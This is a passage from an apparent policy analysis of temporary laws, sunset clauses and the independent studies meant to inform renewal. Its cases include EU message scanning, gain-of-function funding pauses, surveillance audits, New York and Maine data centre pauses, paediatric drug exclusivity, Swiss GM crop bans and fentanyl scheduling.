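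A company that used the exemption had to publish an annual report on the types and volume of data it processed, the number of cases it identified, user complaints, error rates and safeguards. National governments had to report how many children they had identified and how many offenders courts had convicted. The European Commission then had to assess the scanning, including whether the protection it gave children justified the intrusion on everyone else.

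The Commission concluded in its December 2023 report that the data were insufficient for a definitive answer. Companies had used different measures, and national figures were incomplete. Even with complete figures, it would have been difficult to link convictions to company reports, because a conviction can come years after a report and may depend on other evidence.

Companies needed a common definition of error rates because the same results can produce very different figures. For example, software might scan 100 million messages, of which 1,000 contain illegal material. If it flags 900 of those and wrongly flags 0.01% of the innocent messages, or about 10,000, one company could report an error rate of 0.01%, the share of innocent messages it flagged. Another company with identical results could report 92%, the share of its alerts that were wrong. A third might count only successful complaints,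 though many wrongly flagged users may never complain. None of these figures includes the 100 illegal messages that the software missed.

The Commission also had a stake in the outcome, because in 2022 it had proposed a permanent law under which authorities could order companies to scan. It deserves some credit for admitting that it couldn't establish proportionality, but an independent body with access to a random sample of alerts might have come closer to an answer.

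The EU extended the permission in 2024 without resolving the question, and it expired on 3 April 2026. Companies then lost their exemption from the confidentiality rules and needed another legal basis to continue scanning. The duty to report was part of the same temporary regulation, so it expired too. A better design would keep that duty in force for a year or two longer, so that companies still have to report on the last period of scanning.

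### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US government used outside experts more heavily for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a virus new abilities, sometimes to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

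The pause was to last until the government had completed a review and adopted a policy, so it resembled a study-triggered expiry, although it was not a law. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, was to recommend a policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits for the panel.

Gryphon estimated the risks and the advisory board recommended a policy, and this separation made it easier to tell facts from judgements. But the NIH, which funded much of the research under review, also paid Gryphon and provided staff support for the board. An office that did not fund virus research would have been a better client.

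Gryphon's larger problem was that nobody had collected good data on how often people in high-security laboratories make mistakes. It therefore mostly estimated how much more dangerous a modified virus would be than an ordinary one, not the absolute chance that an experiment would start a pandemic. This gap is serious because a tenfold increase in risk matters much less if the original risk is one in a billion than if it is one in a thousand. During the pause, which lasted more than three years, the government did not make laboratories keep comparable records of accidents and near misses.

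In May 2016 the advisory board recommended that a small group of especially risky projects get extra review before being funded. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted such a system in December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause at the same time. The system covered only research the department funded, so a privately funded laboratory could avoid it. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had not defined clearly enough which research needed the extra review.

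### Powers and safeguards worth writing into the law

The table compares the bodies that carried out the main studies.

| Study body | Independence | Expertise | Money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department inspector general | Does not run the searches | Relied on the department's lawyers | Permanent office, but its website lost funding | Documents, staff and system demonstrations |
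| Privacy board staff | One remaining member, no vote | Specialist staff | Permanent federal body | Classified documents and briefings |
| European Commission | Had proposed a scanning law | Own specialists | Own budget, with companies paying to collect data | Company and national reports |
| Gryphon Scientific | Paid by the NIH | Specialist contractor | Temporary contract | Published research and experts, but few accident data |

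The most useful access was fairly modest. Justice Department lawyers discovered the filter by watching people use the system, and an audit of the official search log would not have revealed it. A study body should therefore be able to watch ordinary users, run its own tests and inspect a random sample of raw records. For an AI product, it would need a working copy with the same settings customers get, because a company's incident log contains only what the company recognised as an incident.

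Before the temporary period starts, the law should also specify what to record, because a legal right to see records is of little use if nobody has kept them. For Section 702, this means logging every retrieval of an American's messages, whatever the method and whatever the software calls it. For message scanning, it means using one definition of an error and testing regularly for missed material.

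Secrecy doesn't have to prevent outside review. Britain gave the lawyer who reviewed its surveillance powers in 2015 access to secret material, and a legislature can require security clearances for reviewers and a confidential annex to their report. A company's trade secrets can get similar protection. The study body, not the agency or company, should decide what the public version concludes, though the agency can still check it for factual errors and genuinely secret information.

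Independence also has to last through a change of government. Fixed terms and limits on removing members can help, and the law can name a body, such as the national auditor, to take over if a board loses its quorum. The legislature should set aside the money for the whole study at the start, because otherwise a hostile minister can stop the work without repealing anything.

Finally, the law needs to attach a consequence to missing a publication deadline. The government kept its permission to collect after the legal deadline for declassifying the March 2026 opinion passed. Congress could have allowed collection to continue after expiry only if a redacted version of the opinion was published. An agency that wanted to keep its powers would then have had a strong reason to release the evidence. Under a temporary ban, the law would instead have to let a company sell afterwards only if it handed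 over the data.

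## Whether the study arrives before the law expires

Even a well-funded, independent study body with full access has less time for research than the length of a temporary law suggests, because starting the study and getting the findings to legislators take up much of the term.

### Seven months out of thirty-six

Suppose a ban takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires on 31 December 2029. A study of its effects might run like this.

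| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | January to June 2027 | 6 |
| Appointment of the study body | July to October 2027 | 4 |
| Data access and recruitment | November 2027 to February 2028 | 4 |
| Observation | March to September 2028 | 7 |
| Analysis and writing | October 2028 to March 2029 | 6 |
| Review and publication | April to June 2029 | 3 |
| Legislative debate | July to December 2029 | 6 |

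These durations are guesses, but they aren't pessimistic. The French government took about four months to fill the remaining seats on its video surveillance committee after the committee had started work. The British crop researchers published thirteen months after their last spring-crop measurements, and this timeline allows nine. Funding takes six months because the legislature in this example passes the ban between budgets.

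For a law lasting *T* months, this schedule leaves *T* − 29 months for observation. A two-year law leaves none, a three-year law leaves seven, and a five-year law leaves thirty-one. Delays usually shorten the observation period, because it is the only step that researchers can cut without missing a deadline or skipping a vote. Under a three-year law, a five-month dispute over access to company records would leave two months for observation.

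Even seven months is shorter than a school year, so the year-long toy trial described earlier would not fit under this law. The drafter can recover up to ten months by funding the study in the same bill as the ban and assigning it to an existing body. Studies that use laboratory tests or records from other places can also be much quicker, since they don't have to wait for anything to happen under the new law.

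### A report on assault weapons that came too early

A report can also be due too soon. Congress told the Attorney General to start studying the ten-year assault weapons ban of 1994 after twelve months and to report within thirty months. The Justice Department's research agency hired the Urban Institute, a think tank, which delivered the evaluation by Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper on time in March 1997. The ban still had seven and a half years to run, and the law ordered no further report.

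Roth and Koper could detect changes in the gun market. Prices of the banned guns had jumped while Congress debated the ban, and manufacturers had rushed to produce extra stock before it took effect. Prices then returned to roughly their old level. Police requests to trace assault weapons fell by 20% between 1994 and 1995, compared with 11% for all guns, which suggested that criminals were using somewhat fewer assault weapons.

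The study could not establish that the ban affected murder. Its best estimate was that the ban reduced gun murders in 1995 by 6.7% compared with the existing trend, but with only one full year of data after the ban, it could not rule out chance. The law also let people keep and resell guns and magazines they already owned, so any effect on crime would probably build slowly.

A rough calculation shows how little one year could reveal. If gun murders vary from year to year by *s* for reasons researchers can't explain, the smallest effect they have an 80% chance of detecting after *k* years is about

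2.8*s*/√*k*.

With *s* at 5%, that is 14% after one year and just under 6% after six. Koper later estimated that criminals had used assault weapons in about 2% to 8% of gun crimes before the ban. On these assumptions, a one-year study would probably have missed the effect even if all of those crimes had disappeared. The law's limit on magazines holding more than ten rounds could in principle have had a larger effect, because criminals used those magazines more often than assault weapons, but millions of older ones remained on the market.

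In a July 2004 update, Koper and colleagues found that the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons had fallen by between 17% and 72% in the cities they examined. However, steady or rising use of other guns with large magazines had offset this through at least the late 1990s. They thought it was still too early for a firm conclusion, and expected the effect of renewal on gun violence to be small at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably.

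This was much better evidence, but it came late for a decision due in September. The Senate had already voted in March, by 52 to 47, to attach a ten-year extension to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, and had then defeated the whole bill. The ban lapsed on 13 September 2004. Congress could have ordered an early report on prices and production, and a second report, in the eighth year, on violence. The second might still have been inconclusive, but it would have used about six years of data and reached legislators before they voted.

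### Audits of conduct that was already old

A report can also arrive shortly before a renewal vote but describe events from years earlier. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI get secret court orders for business records. From 2006, the National Security Agency also used the law to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which the public learned from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. The Justice Department's inspector general published four audits of the FBI's use of the power.

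| Period the audit covered | Published | Next sunset | Age of the newest evidence at that sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | March 2007 | 31 December 2009 | 4 years |
| 2006 | March 2008 | 31 December 2009 | 3 years |
| 2007–2009 | May 2015 | 1 June 2015 | 5 years 5 months |
| 2012–2014 | September 2016 | 15 December 2019 | 5 years |

All four audits came out before the next expiry date, but the last column shows a weaker record than that count suggests. Congress ordered the first two in its 2006 renewal, and the inspector general published both well before the 2009 sunset. Congress then extended the power four times between December 2009 and May 2011, and at each vote the most recent audit covered conduct from 2006 or earlier.

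The third audit appeared eleven days before the power expired. It found that the Justice Department did not adopt final rules for protecting Americans' information under Section 215 until 2013, seven years after Congress called for them. FBI agents did not tell the auditors of any major case developments that resulted from the records. Both findings would have been useful in 2011, when Congress renewed the power for four years.

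The fourth audit came out more than three years before the next sunset, but Congress had already changed the law in June 2015 by ending bulk collection under Section 215. Part of what the auditors examined therefore no longer existed when they published. An audit covering 2016 to 2018 would have been much more useful for the 2019 decision.

Some delay is hard to avoid when a report contains secrets, because the agencies have to check which parts the public may read. But the same office reviewed Section 702 promptly, so the delay doesn't have to last years. Drafters can encourage promptness by setting a maximum age for the evidence as well as a due date for the report. For example, the law could require data from at least part of the final eighteen months before the vote.

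### A one-year ban with a standing council

Britain can ban a new drug for only twelve months and still get advice before the ban expires. Since 2011, ministers have been able to make temporary class drug orders, which prohibit making, importing or supplying a substance while the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs considers permanent control. The orders do not criminalise possession for personal use. When ministers ask whether to impose a temporary ban, the council aims to reply within twenty working days.

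The first order took effect on 5 April 2012 and covered methoxetamine, which sellers promoted as a legal alternative to ketamine. The council published its full report that October, six months into the ban, and recommended permanent control. Parliament agreed, and the permanent ban began on 26 February 2013, more than five weeks before the temporary one would have expired.

The council was so quick because it already existed. It had members, a secretariat and contacts at poisons services and laboratories, so it skipped the first ten months of the earlier timetable. It also relied mostly on chemistry, doctors' enquiries to the poisons service, hospital cases, users' own accounts and existing knowledge of ketamine, and didn't try to observe methoxetamine's effects on people over several years.

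This is decent evidence of acute harm but weak evidence of how common or lasting the harm is. Much of a well-studied drug's record can apply to a new drug that closely resembles it, but an unfamiliar substance has no such record to draw on. Twelve months isn't always enough either. The government put a group of stimulants related to methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, under temporary control in 2015, made a second order in 2016 and controlled them permanently in 2017.

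Since 2016, Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act has generally prohibited the supply of such drugs, so a temporary order can now lapse without making the drug legal to sell. This eases some of the pressure on the council. An AI ban could copy the twelve-month limit if a permanent body already had staff who tested similar products, but that limit would be reckless for a commission that was still being set up.

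### New York's ban on biometrics in schools

Legislators can also deal with a late study by keeping a ban in force at least until the study arrives. New York took this approach in December 2020, after the school district in Lockport, near Buffalo, switched on a facial recognition system. The state banned schools from buying or using biometric identifying technology, which includes facial recognition and fingerprint readers, until 1 July 2022 or until the state education commissioner authorised it, whichever came later. The commissioner could not authorise the technology before receiving a study from the state's Office of Information Technology Services.

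The office published its report in August 2023, thirteen months after the date in the law. It concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools might outweigh the benefits. The report cited higher rates of false matches for children, women and people of colour, among others. It also noted that most school shooters had been current students at the school, so a facial recognition system would not flag them unless staff already thought they were dangerous. It was more favourable to fingerprint readers for tasks such as paying for lunch.

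On 27 September 2023 the commissioner, Betty Rosa, prohibited facial recognition in schools and let each district decide whether to use other biometric technology, after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. Under an ordinary sunset clause, schools could have installed facial recognition for almost fifteen months before she decided. Some of those systems would probably have been expensive to remove.

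The delay also kept schools from using fingerprint readers for the same fifteen months, although the report raised much less concern about them. A study of several technologies could avoid this if it reported on the easier ones first and the ban on each ended separately.

Delivering the report did not lift New York's ban by itself, because the commissioner still had to act. That prevented a hurried report from legalising the technology, but it also meant the commissioner could have kept the ban in place indefinitely by doing nothing.

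### New York's pause on large data centres

New York's newer measure depends more directly on the study. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that paused state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. Data centres house the computers that run AI and other online services. According to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*, the state had four very large data centres and applications for 39 more. Residents and campaigners worry about electricity bills, water and noise.

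The order requires the Department of Environmental Conservation to hold applications it had not already judged complete. The hold lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, submits a final environmental impact statement with findings, according to ISOC LIVE's summary, *New York State E.O. 62*. The order doesn't affect local permits, and it exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

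Hochul described the pause as lasting up to a year, but Kosek and Lee (2026) advise builders in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the order ends with the department's findings and that one year is a target. Elsewhere in the legal alert, they call twelve months a requirement. Whether the year is a target or a requirement, the order sets no date for permits to resume if the department is late.

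The review began fairly quickly because the department added it to a case it had already opened on connecting large electricity users to the grid. That case had staff and a timetable, including a staff paper due by 12 February 2027, according to Barclay Damon's *New York Public Service Commission Commences Proceeding to Address Interconnection Reforms*. The department's parent body, the Public Service Commission, issued a draft list of subjects for the review in mid-September, about two months into the pause.

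The shortcut created a dispute over what the review should cover. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) reports that the draft lists water, wildlife, noise and public health among the possible effects. But 24 groups including Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, complained in November that the draft mainly considers the effects of new rules for grid connections. They want the review to cover all the effects of data centres on their surroundings and to give the environment and health departments defined roles, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026).

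The review can't investigate a subject that the final scope omits. New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026) reports that 56 legislators asked for a comment period of 120 days instead of 30, with five public hearings. That would have kept comments open until mid-January, halfway through the year, and the commission would still have had to settle the questions. Judging by *Protect New York from Data Center Threats*, a campaign page from the environmental group NRDC, the commission moved the deadline from 20 October to 4 November.

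By 4 November, 113 of the 365 days had passed. In the remaining eight months or so, the department has to settle the scope, write a draft review, take public comments on it, publish a final version and issue findings. New York's environmental rules require at least thirty days for comments on the draft and at least ten days between the final version and the findings. This schedule leaves enough time to review existing evidence, but not to collect a year of new measurements at data centres. readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026) reports that Earthjustice has also asked for a second technical conference, on powering data centres with renewable energy.

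Each extra round of consultation also prolongs the pause, which suits the people asking for more consultation, though their objections may still be right. Under the order, the pause ends when the review is submitted, whatever its quality, so a fast, narrow review would be enough. The pause can also end before the state adopts new standards. A separate report on water use is due within twelve months, but ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies, describes that work as independent of the pause.

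Some campaigners want far more time. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch originally proposed about three years and hopes for an extension close to that. JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits* describes an earlier bill that required an environmental review, nine regional hearings and at least three years before the state issued final regulations. That bill combined a trigger with a long minimum wait, so even an efficient department could not have ended the ban early.

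The legislature chose a fixed term instead. Its Responsible Data Center Development Act passed on 4 June by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. It would pause certain permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more for one year from its effective date. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that the bill would exempt projects already under construction, while exemption from the order depends only on whether an application was complete.

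Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an executive order was the fastest way to act (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*). The bill was still making its way to her on 2 December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). If she signs it, some large projects may have to wait until the fixed year has ended and the department has made its findings.

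### Maine's study without a ban

Maine's legislature passed a similar ban in April 2026, with a better timetable than either of New York's. *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have stopped state and local permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027. A new council, with $95,000 for outside help, would have had to report by 1 February 2027, nine months before the ban was due to end.

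The nine months between the report and the ban's expiry fit the legislature's calendar. In odd-numbered years, Maine's legislators normally finish by mid-June, and an ordinary law takes effect ninety days after they adjourn. They could have spent more than four months on the report and still had a new law in force by mid-September, about six weeks before the ban expired. Many sunset clauses don't allow for the delay between passing a law and its taking effect.

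Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. She wrote that a moratorium was appropriate but objected that the bill did not exempt a $550 million data centre planned for a closed paper mill in Jay (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). She would have signed it with that exemption. A majority of the state's representatives voted to override the veto but fell short of the required two-thirds, and Mills created a council by executive order a few hours later (The Maine Wire, 2026).

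*Executive Order 5* (Mills, 2026) kept the study and dropped the ban. It set a deadline of 29 January 2027, three days earlier than the bill's, and gave seats on the council to large electricity users or developers, which the bill had not done. The Maine Data Center Advisory Council began meeting in June and planned to draft its recommendations between September and December.

The council has kept to that plan and had a draft report out for public comment by early December (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*). The proposed rules would remove several incentives that developers often look for (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*). Unless the final version is badly delayed, legislators will have it near the start of their session, the same time they would have had it under the vetoed bill.

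So Maine did not need a ban to get a report on time. Data centres already operate elsewhere, and the council could study other states' laws, electricity forecasts and existing safeguards without waiting for a new one to open in Maine. During those months, a ban would have kept the state from approving projects it might later regret. That is a benefit when a building will use power and water for decades, but it does not affect the quality of the report.

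Towns have provided some of that protection themselves. *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers* (Butts, 2026) lists Wells, Wiscasset and six other municipalities as acting without a statewide ban. The two legislators presented their plan on 12 November, about three weeks before reports of the council's draft, so even an early study can arrive after people have made up their minds.

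### Choosing between a date and a trigger

The measures in New York and Maine treat a late study quite differently.

| Measure | When the ban ends | If the study is late |
|---|---|---|
| New York schools law | 1 July 2022 or the commissioner's authorisation, whichever is later | The ban continues |
| New York data centre order | When the department submits its final review and findings | The ban continues |
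| New York legislature's bill | One year after it takes effect | The ban ends unless the legislature extends it |
| Maine's vetoed bill | 1 November 2027 | The ban ends unless the legislature extends it |
| Maine's order | There is no ban | Permits continue as before |

Whether a fixed expiry date or a trigger is better depends partly on the legislature's best guess about harm. In the earlier interview example, the loss is 40 a year if the software is allowed and 30 if it is banned. Suppose the study will settle the question and get used, but arrives a year after the planned expiry date. The loss for that year is 40 with a fixed date, because the ban lapses, and 30 with a trigger that keeps the ban in force.

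But a trigger may also slow the study. If the study is *D* years late, the trigger costs 30*D*, which exceeds the fixed date's cost of 40 once *D* is more than one and a third. If the study would have been a year late anyway, the trigger is worth having only if it adds less than four months. When the chance of harm is 20% instead of 40%, allowing the software costs 20 a year and banning it costs 40, so the fixed date is better even if the trigger adds no delay.

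This calculation assumes that the legislature can easily restore a lapsed ban. If it can't, or if companies would use the gap to build things that are hard to remove, the trigger looks better. The trigger looks worse if a superficial report would satisfy it, because the ban would then end without anybody having learned much.

A pure trigger also gives legislators no time to act on the study before the law expires. New York's data centre order has the same weakness, because its pause ends and permits resume as soon as the department submits its findings. Maine's bill gave legislators nine months to respond.

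The drafter could combine the two by ending the ban six months after the study body delivers its report, or on a fixed outer date if that comes first. The outer date stops a slow study from prolonging the ban indefinitely. The drafter can set it by adding up the steps in the timetable and allowing some extra time, which comes to about five years for most studies of people using a new product. The six months should begin only after somebody other than the report's author, such as the state auditor, confirms that the report answers the questions in the law.

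## What legislatures do with the findings

A report can arrive months before the vote and still have no effect on it. A legislature's decision can also match a study's advice by coincidence, so a match alone doesn't show that the legislature acted on the study.

### How to code follow-through

For each law, a researcher can record four things:

1. what the study found
2. what it recommended, if anything
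3. what the legislature enacted
4. whether the record shows that the study was a reason

Each recommendation needs its own entry, because legislatures often accept some and reject others. The first three items come straight from documents, but the fourth takes judgement. The evidence that a study influenced a decision is strong if a government gave up a position it held before the study, or if legislators made an obscure change and gave the study as their reason. A citation in support of something they already wanted is weak evidence.

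A simple count of agreements would be misleading. Suppose studies recommend renewal 80% of the time, and legislatures renew 80% of the time without reading them. The two would still agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If observed agreement were 80%, kappa would be only 0.375, a little over a third of the possible improvement on chance. Nobody has coded enough technology laws to calculate kappa for them, so for now the best evidence comes from well-documented individual cases.

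### Britain's surveillance law

In April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down the directive behind Britain's rules on communications data, the records of who contacted whom, when and how. Ministers feared that phone and internet companies would delete these records, so Parliament rushed through the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act in July, with a sunset on 31 December 2016. The Act also ordered David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, to examine the threats, the powers and the safeguards, and to report on whether Britain needed a new law.

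In *A Question of Trust*, Anderson (2015) made 124 recommendations about eighteen months before the sunset. He had the highest level of security clearance and unrestricted access to the intelligence agencies, and he consulted companies, judges and civil liberties groups. He thought almost nobody could understand the existing law, and called this "undemocratic, unnecessary and – in the long run – intolerable". The table compares some of his main recommendations with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

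| Anderson's recommendation | The 2016 Act |
|---|---|
| Replace the existing powers with one comprehensive law | Largely adopted |
| Have judges authorise all warrants | A minister issues the warrant and a judge must approve it |
| Keep bulk collection, with stricter safeguards | Adopted, with the same double approval |
| Don't make companies keep records of the websites people visit without a detailed case for it | Parliament created the power after a committee examined the case |
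| Replace three oversight commissioners with one commission | One commissioner, but no commission recognised in law |
| Allow appeals from the tribunal that hears surveillance complaints | Adopted |

In *The Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, Anderson (2016) estimated that the Act reflected more than 90% of his recommendations, or all but twelve at most. He was judging the influence of his own report, though he also listed where Parliament had departed from his advice. The percentage also counts a small procedural fix the same as a recommendation on who signs warrants.

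The change in how warrants are approved is the best evidence that the report mattered. Ministers had authorised interception warrants without a judge. When Anderson published his report, the prime minister's office hinted that it would reject his proposal to require a judge's approval, according to Benton's news digest *UK intelligence agencies should keep mass surveillance powers, report says*. According to the Independent Surveillance Review, another inquiry from that year, Anderson argued that ministers rarely face political consequences for the warrants they sign and that approval by judges would improve public confidence. The government eventually gave judges a veto, which was much closer to Anderson's position than to its own starting point.

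Anderson's report was one of several pressures for a new law. He noted that three studies in 2015 had identified the need for a comprehensive law, and two members of Parliament were challenging the 2014 Act in court. Still, a minister told Parliament on the day of publication that the report offered "a firm basis for consulting on our new legislation" (Hansard (2015)), and the bill that followed had much the same structure as his proposals.

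Parliament went beyond the evidence in one respect when it included all four bulk powers in the Act. The opposition Labour Party had asked for a further review of these powers while the bill was going through. Big Brother Watch's *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) quotes Anderson's conclusion that the agencies had proved an operational case for three of them but not yet for the fourth, hacking equipment in bulk.

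The new Act became law a month before the old one expired. It has no sunset clause but requires a review within six years. According to the Home Office announcement *Lord Anderson publishes review of Investigatory Powers Act*, the department appointed Anderson to carry out another independent review in 2023. Parliament amended the Act the following year.

### Paying companies to test medicines on children

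In the 1990s American doctors routinely gave children medicines that companies had tested only on adults. Congress responded in 1997 with paediatric exclusivity, which gave a company six more months without competition from cheaper generic copies if it carried out the studies in children that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requested. The provision was set to expire on 1 January 2002, and the law required a report a year earlier. The report had to address how well the incentive worked, whether it was large enough, what it cost consumers and taxpayers, and what Congress should change.

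The FDA report *The Pediatric Exclusivity Provision* (2001) answered all four. In under three years, the agency had requested 332 studies, and companies had completed at least 58 and earned exclusivity for 25 drugs. The FDA concluded that the incentive had done more to produce studies in children than any earlier law or regulation. But it did nothing for drugs whose patents had run out, including six of the ten drugs that children used most without adequate labelling. It was also too weak for drugs with low sales, and for newborns, whom researchers often can't study until they have results from older children.

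The FDA estimated that the delay to generic drugs would cost consumers $13.9 billion over twenty years, or about $695 million a year. That was roughly half of one percent of national spending on medicines, but people without insurance would bear the heaviest burden. The agency expected large savings from better treatment but did not try to estimate the total. It calculated only that, for five serious illnesses, closing a quarter of the gap in hospitalisation rates between children and middle-aged adults would save $228 million a year.

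Congress renewed the incentive in U.S. Congress' *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act* (2002) and acted on some of the FDA's advice.

| FDA's advice | The 2002 renewal |
|---|---|
| Renew the incentive | Renewed until October 2007 |
| Drop the priority list of drugs to study | Dropped |
| Drop the second six-month period | Kept |
| Drop optional written agreements with companies | Kept |
| Consider ways to get drugs without patents studied | New public research programme, with $200 million authorised for its first year |
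| Consider an incentive for studies in newborns | Requests may cover newborns, but with no additional incentive |

The change to the priority list was minor, but it is the clearest sign that legislators used the report. The FDA had complained that updating the list took staff away from reviewing proposals, and that the list misled companies into thinking only listed drugs qualified. The Senate HELP Committee's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act* (2001) cited the FDA's recommendation and repeated these reasons. Lobbyists seem unlikely to have paid much attention to the list, so the report probably caused the change. The programme's renewal is weaker evidence, because drug companies gained billions from the programme and would have pressed to renew it without the report.

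The findings on cost had much less effect. The FDA had advised Congress to shrink the incentive rather than end it if the costs seemed too high. In the Senate committee, Hillary Clinton proposed halving the exclusivity period for drugs with annual sales of at least $800 million, then withdrew the amendment. Seven House Democrats used the FDA's figures to argue against the bill in a dissent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act* (2001). They complained that one company had gained $1.4 billion from a single drug, while the average study cost less than $4 million. The committee rejected an alternative that would have paid companies the cost of their studies plus a 100% profit.

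That alternative looks much cheaper. The FDA put the cost of exclusivity to consumers at $61 million per drug in present value. Its requests averaged about two studies each, so on the dissenters' figures, repaying companies for the studies and adding the extra profit would have cost taxpayers about $17 million per drug. It might also have produced fewer studies, since a profit of about $8 million is a small reward for a company with a billion-dollar product. Congress could have tested this by offering repayment for some drugs and exclusivity for others.

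Congress had the report for a full year before the sunset, but the renewal became law three days after it. For the next round, Congress assigned the main evaluation to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which did not run the programme, and again set the due date a year before expiry.

The FDA also had a separate rule that required studies in children for some drugs. *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe* (Thaul, 2012) recounts that a court struck down the rule in 2002 and Congress restored the power by statute the following year. Congress renewed both programmes in 2007 and made them permanent in 2012. The 2012 law also required the FDA to give its reasons whenever it requests studies that leave out newborns, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. The agency had told Congress about the problem more than eleven years earlier.

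### Switzerland's ban on growing genetically modified crops

Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing GM crops commercially in November 2005, with 55.7% in favour and a majority in every canton. Research trials and imports remained legal. The government then commissioned National Research Programme 59, a 12-million-franc programme of about thirty projects on the benefits and risks of releasing GM plants. Researchers grew GM wheat in field trials and looked for effects on insects, soil and neighbouring plants. Masked activists destroyed part of one trial in 2008.

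The results weren't ready when the ban was due to expire in 2010, so Parliament extended it by three years to wait for them. This short extension was reasonable because legislators knew what evidence was missing, who was collecting it and roughly when it would arrive.

The programme reported in August 2012. Its researchers found no health or environmental risks from genetic engineering itself, as opposed to a particular crop or way of farming. Within months Parliament extended the ban to the end of 2017. It has since extended the ban, originally set for five years, to 2021, 2025 and most recently 2030, for a total of at least 25 years.

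The programme also found that the GM crops then available would bring Swiss farmers only small economic benefits, which complicates accounts that treat this as a plain case of politicians ignoring science. In the earlier calculation, the findings lowered the estimates of both *q*, the chance of harm, and *B*, the yearly loss from banning a harmless technology. Suppose *q* fell to 5% while *H* stayed at 100. Allowing the crops would then carry an expected harm of 5 a year, and a ban would still be the better choice if *B* were below about 5.3. Many Swiss farmers also think that being GM-free helps them sell their food at high prices.

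It is fair to criticize Parliament for continuing to call the ban temporary. If legislators want to keep Swiss farming free of GM crops regardless of how risky the crops are, they could ban them permanently and defend that choice. If they are waiting for better crops or better evidence, they could specify what would be enough to end the ban. They took a small step in this direction in 2021, when they told the government to propose rules for approving plants bred with newer techniques.

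### The US ban on fentanyl-related substances

Chemists can slightly alter fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, to make a new drug that no existing ban names. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a whole class of these variants, defined by chemical structure, including substances nobody had yet made or tested. In February 2020 Congress extended the ban to 6 May 2021 and ordered a study from the GAO.

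GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) came out in April, a few weeks before the ban was due to expire. Law enforcement encounters with these substances had fallen by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. The drop was consistent with a successful ban, but the figures couldn't establish that the ban caused it. China, a major source of these drugs, also banned the whole class in May 2019. Traffickers were also switching to ordinary fentanyl from Mexico, which gave them less reason to invent new versions.

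Court cases had also produced very little evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* cites two people sentenced in federal courts for trafficking fentanyl-related substances in fiscal year 2019 and one in fiscal year 2020, with several cases still pending. Ordinary fentanyl accounted for 895 and 1,023 sentences in the same years. Three cases are far too few to judge whether the ban led to unfair punishments, as its opponents feared, or helped prosecutors much.

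Both sides also cited overdose deaths. Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out that deaths had risen steeply despite the ban. Most of those deaths probably involved ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal, so the rise doesn't prove that the ban failed. But supporters couldn't claim the ban had saved a measurable number of lives.

The GAO gave Congress a set of considerations but did not recommend renewing the ban or letting it lapse. This was an honest response to thin data, but it left legislators with no specific proposal to accept or reject. Congress extended the ban to October 2021, then to January, February, March and December 2022, December 2024, March 2025 and September 2025. In July 2025 it made the ban permanent (Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025)), by 84 votes to 16 in the Senate and 321 to 104 in the House.

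More careful options were available. In 2021 the administration proposed a permanent ban with a faster way to release substances found not to be dangerous, as a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) heard that December. More than 100 civil rights groups objected to the class-wide ban because it exposed more people to mandatory minimum sentences. Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice campaign group, criticised both extending the ban unchanged and simply letting it lapse, and warned that the ban could hold back useful research. The 2025 law made it easier for scientists to get permission to study banned drugs, but it kept the mandatory sentences and left out the faster release.

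### The four cases coded

| Case | Match with the study | Evidence that the study was a reason |
|---|---|---|
| British surveillance | High, with a compromise on warrants | Strong, because the government changed its position |
| Paediatric exclusivity | Mixed: renewed and improved, but with no cut in its cost | Strong for the priority list, weak for renewal |
| Swiss GM crops | Low on safety, but consistent with the finding of small benefits | Weak for every extension after 2012 |
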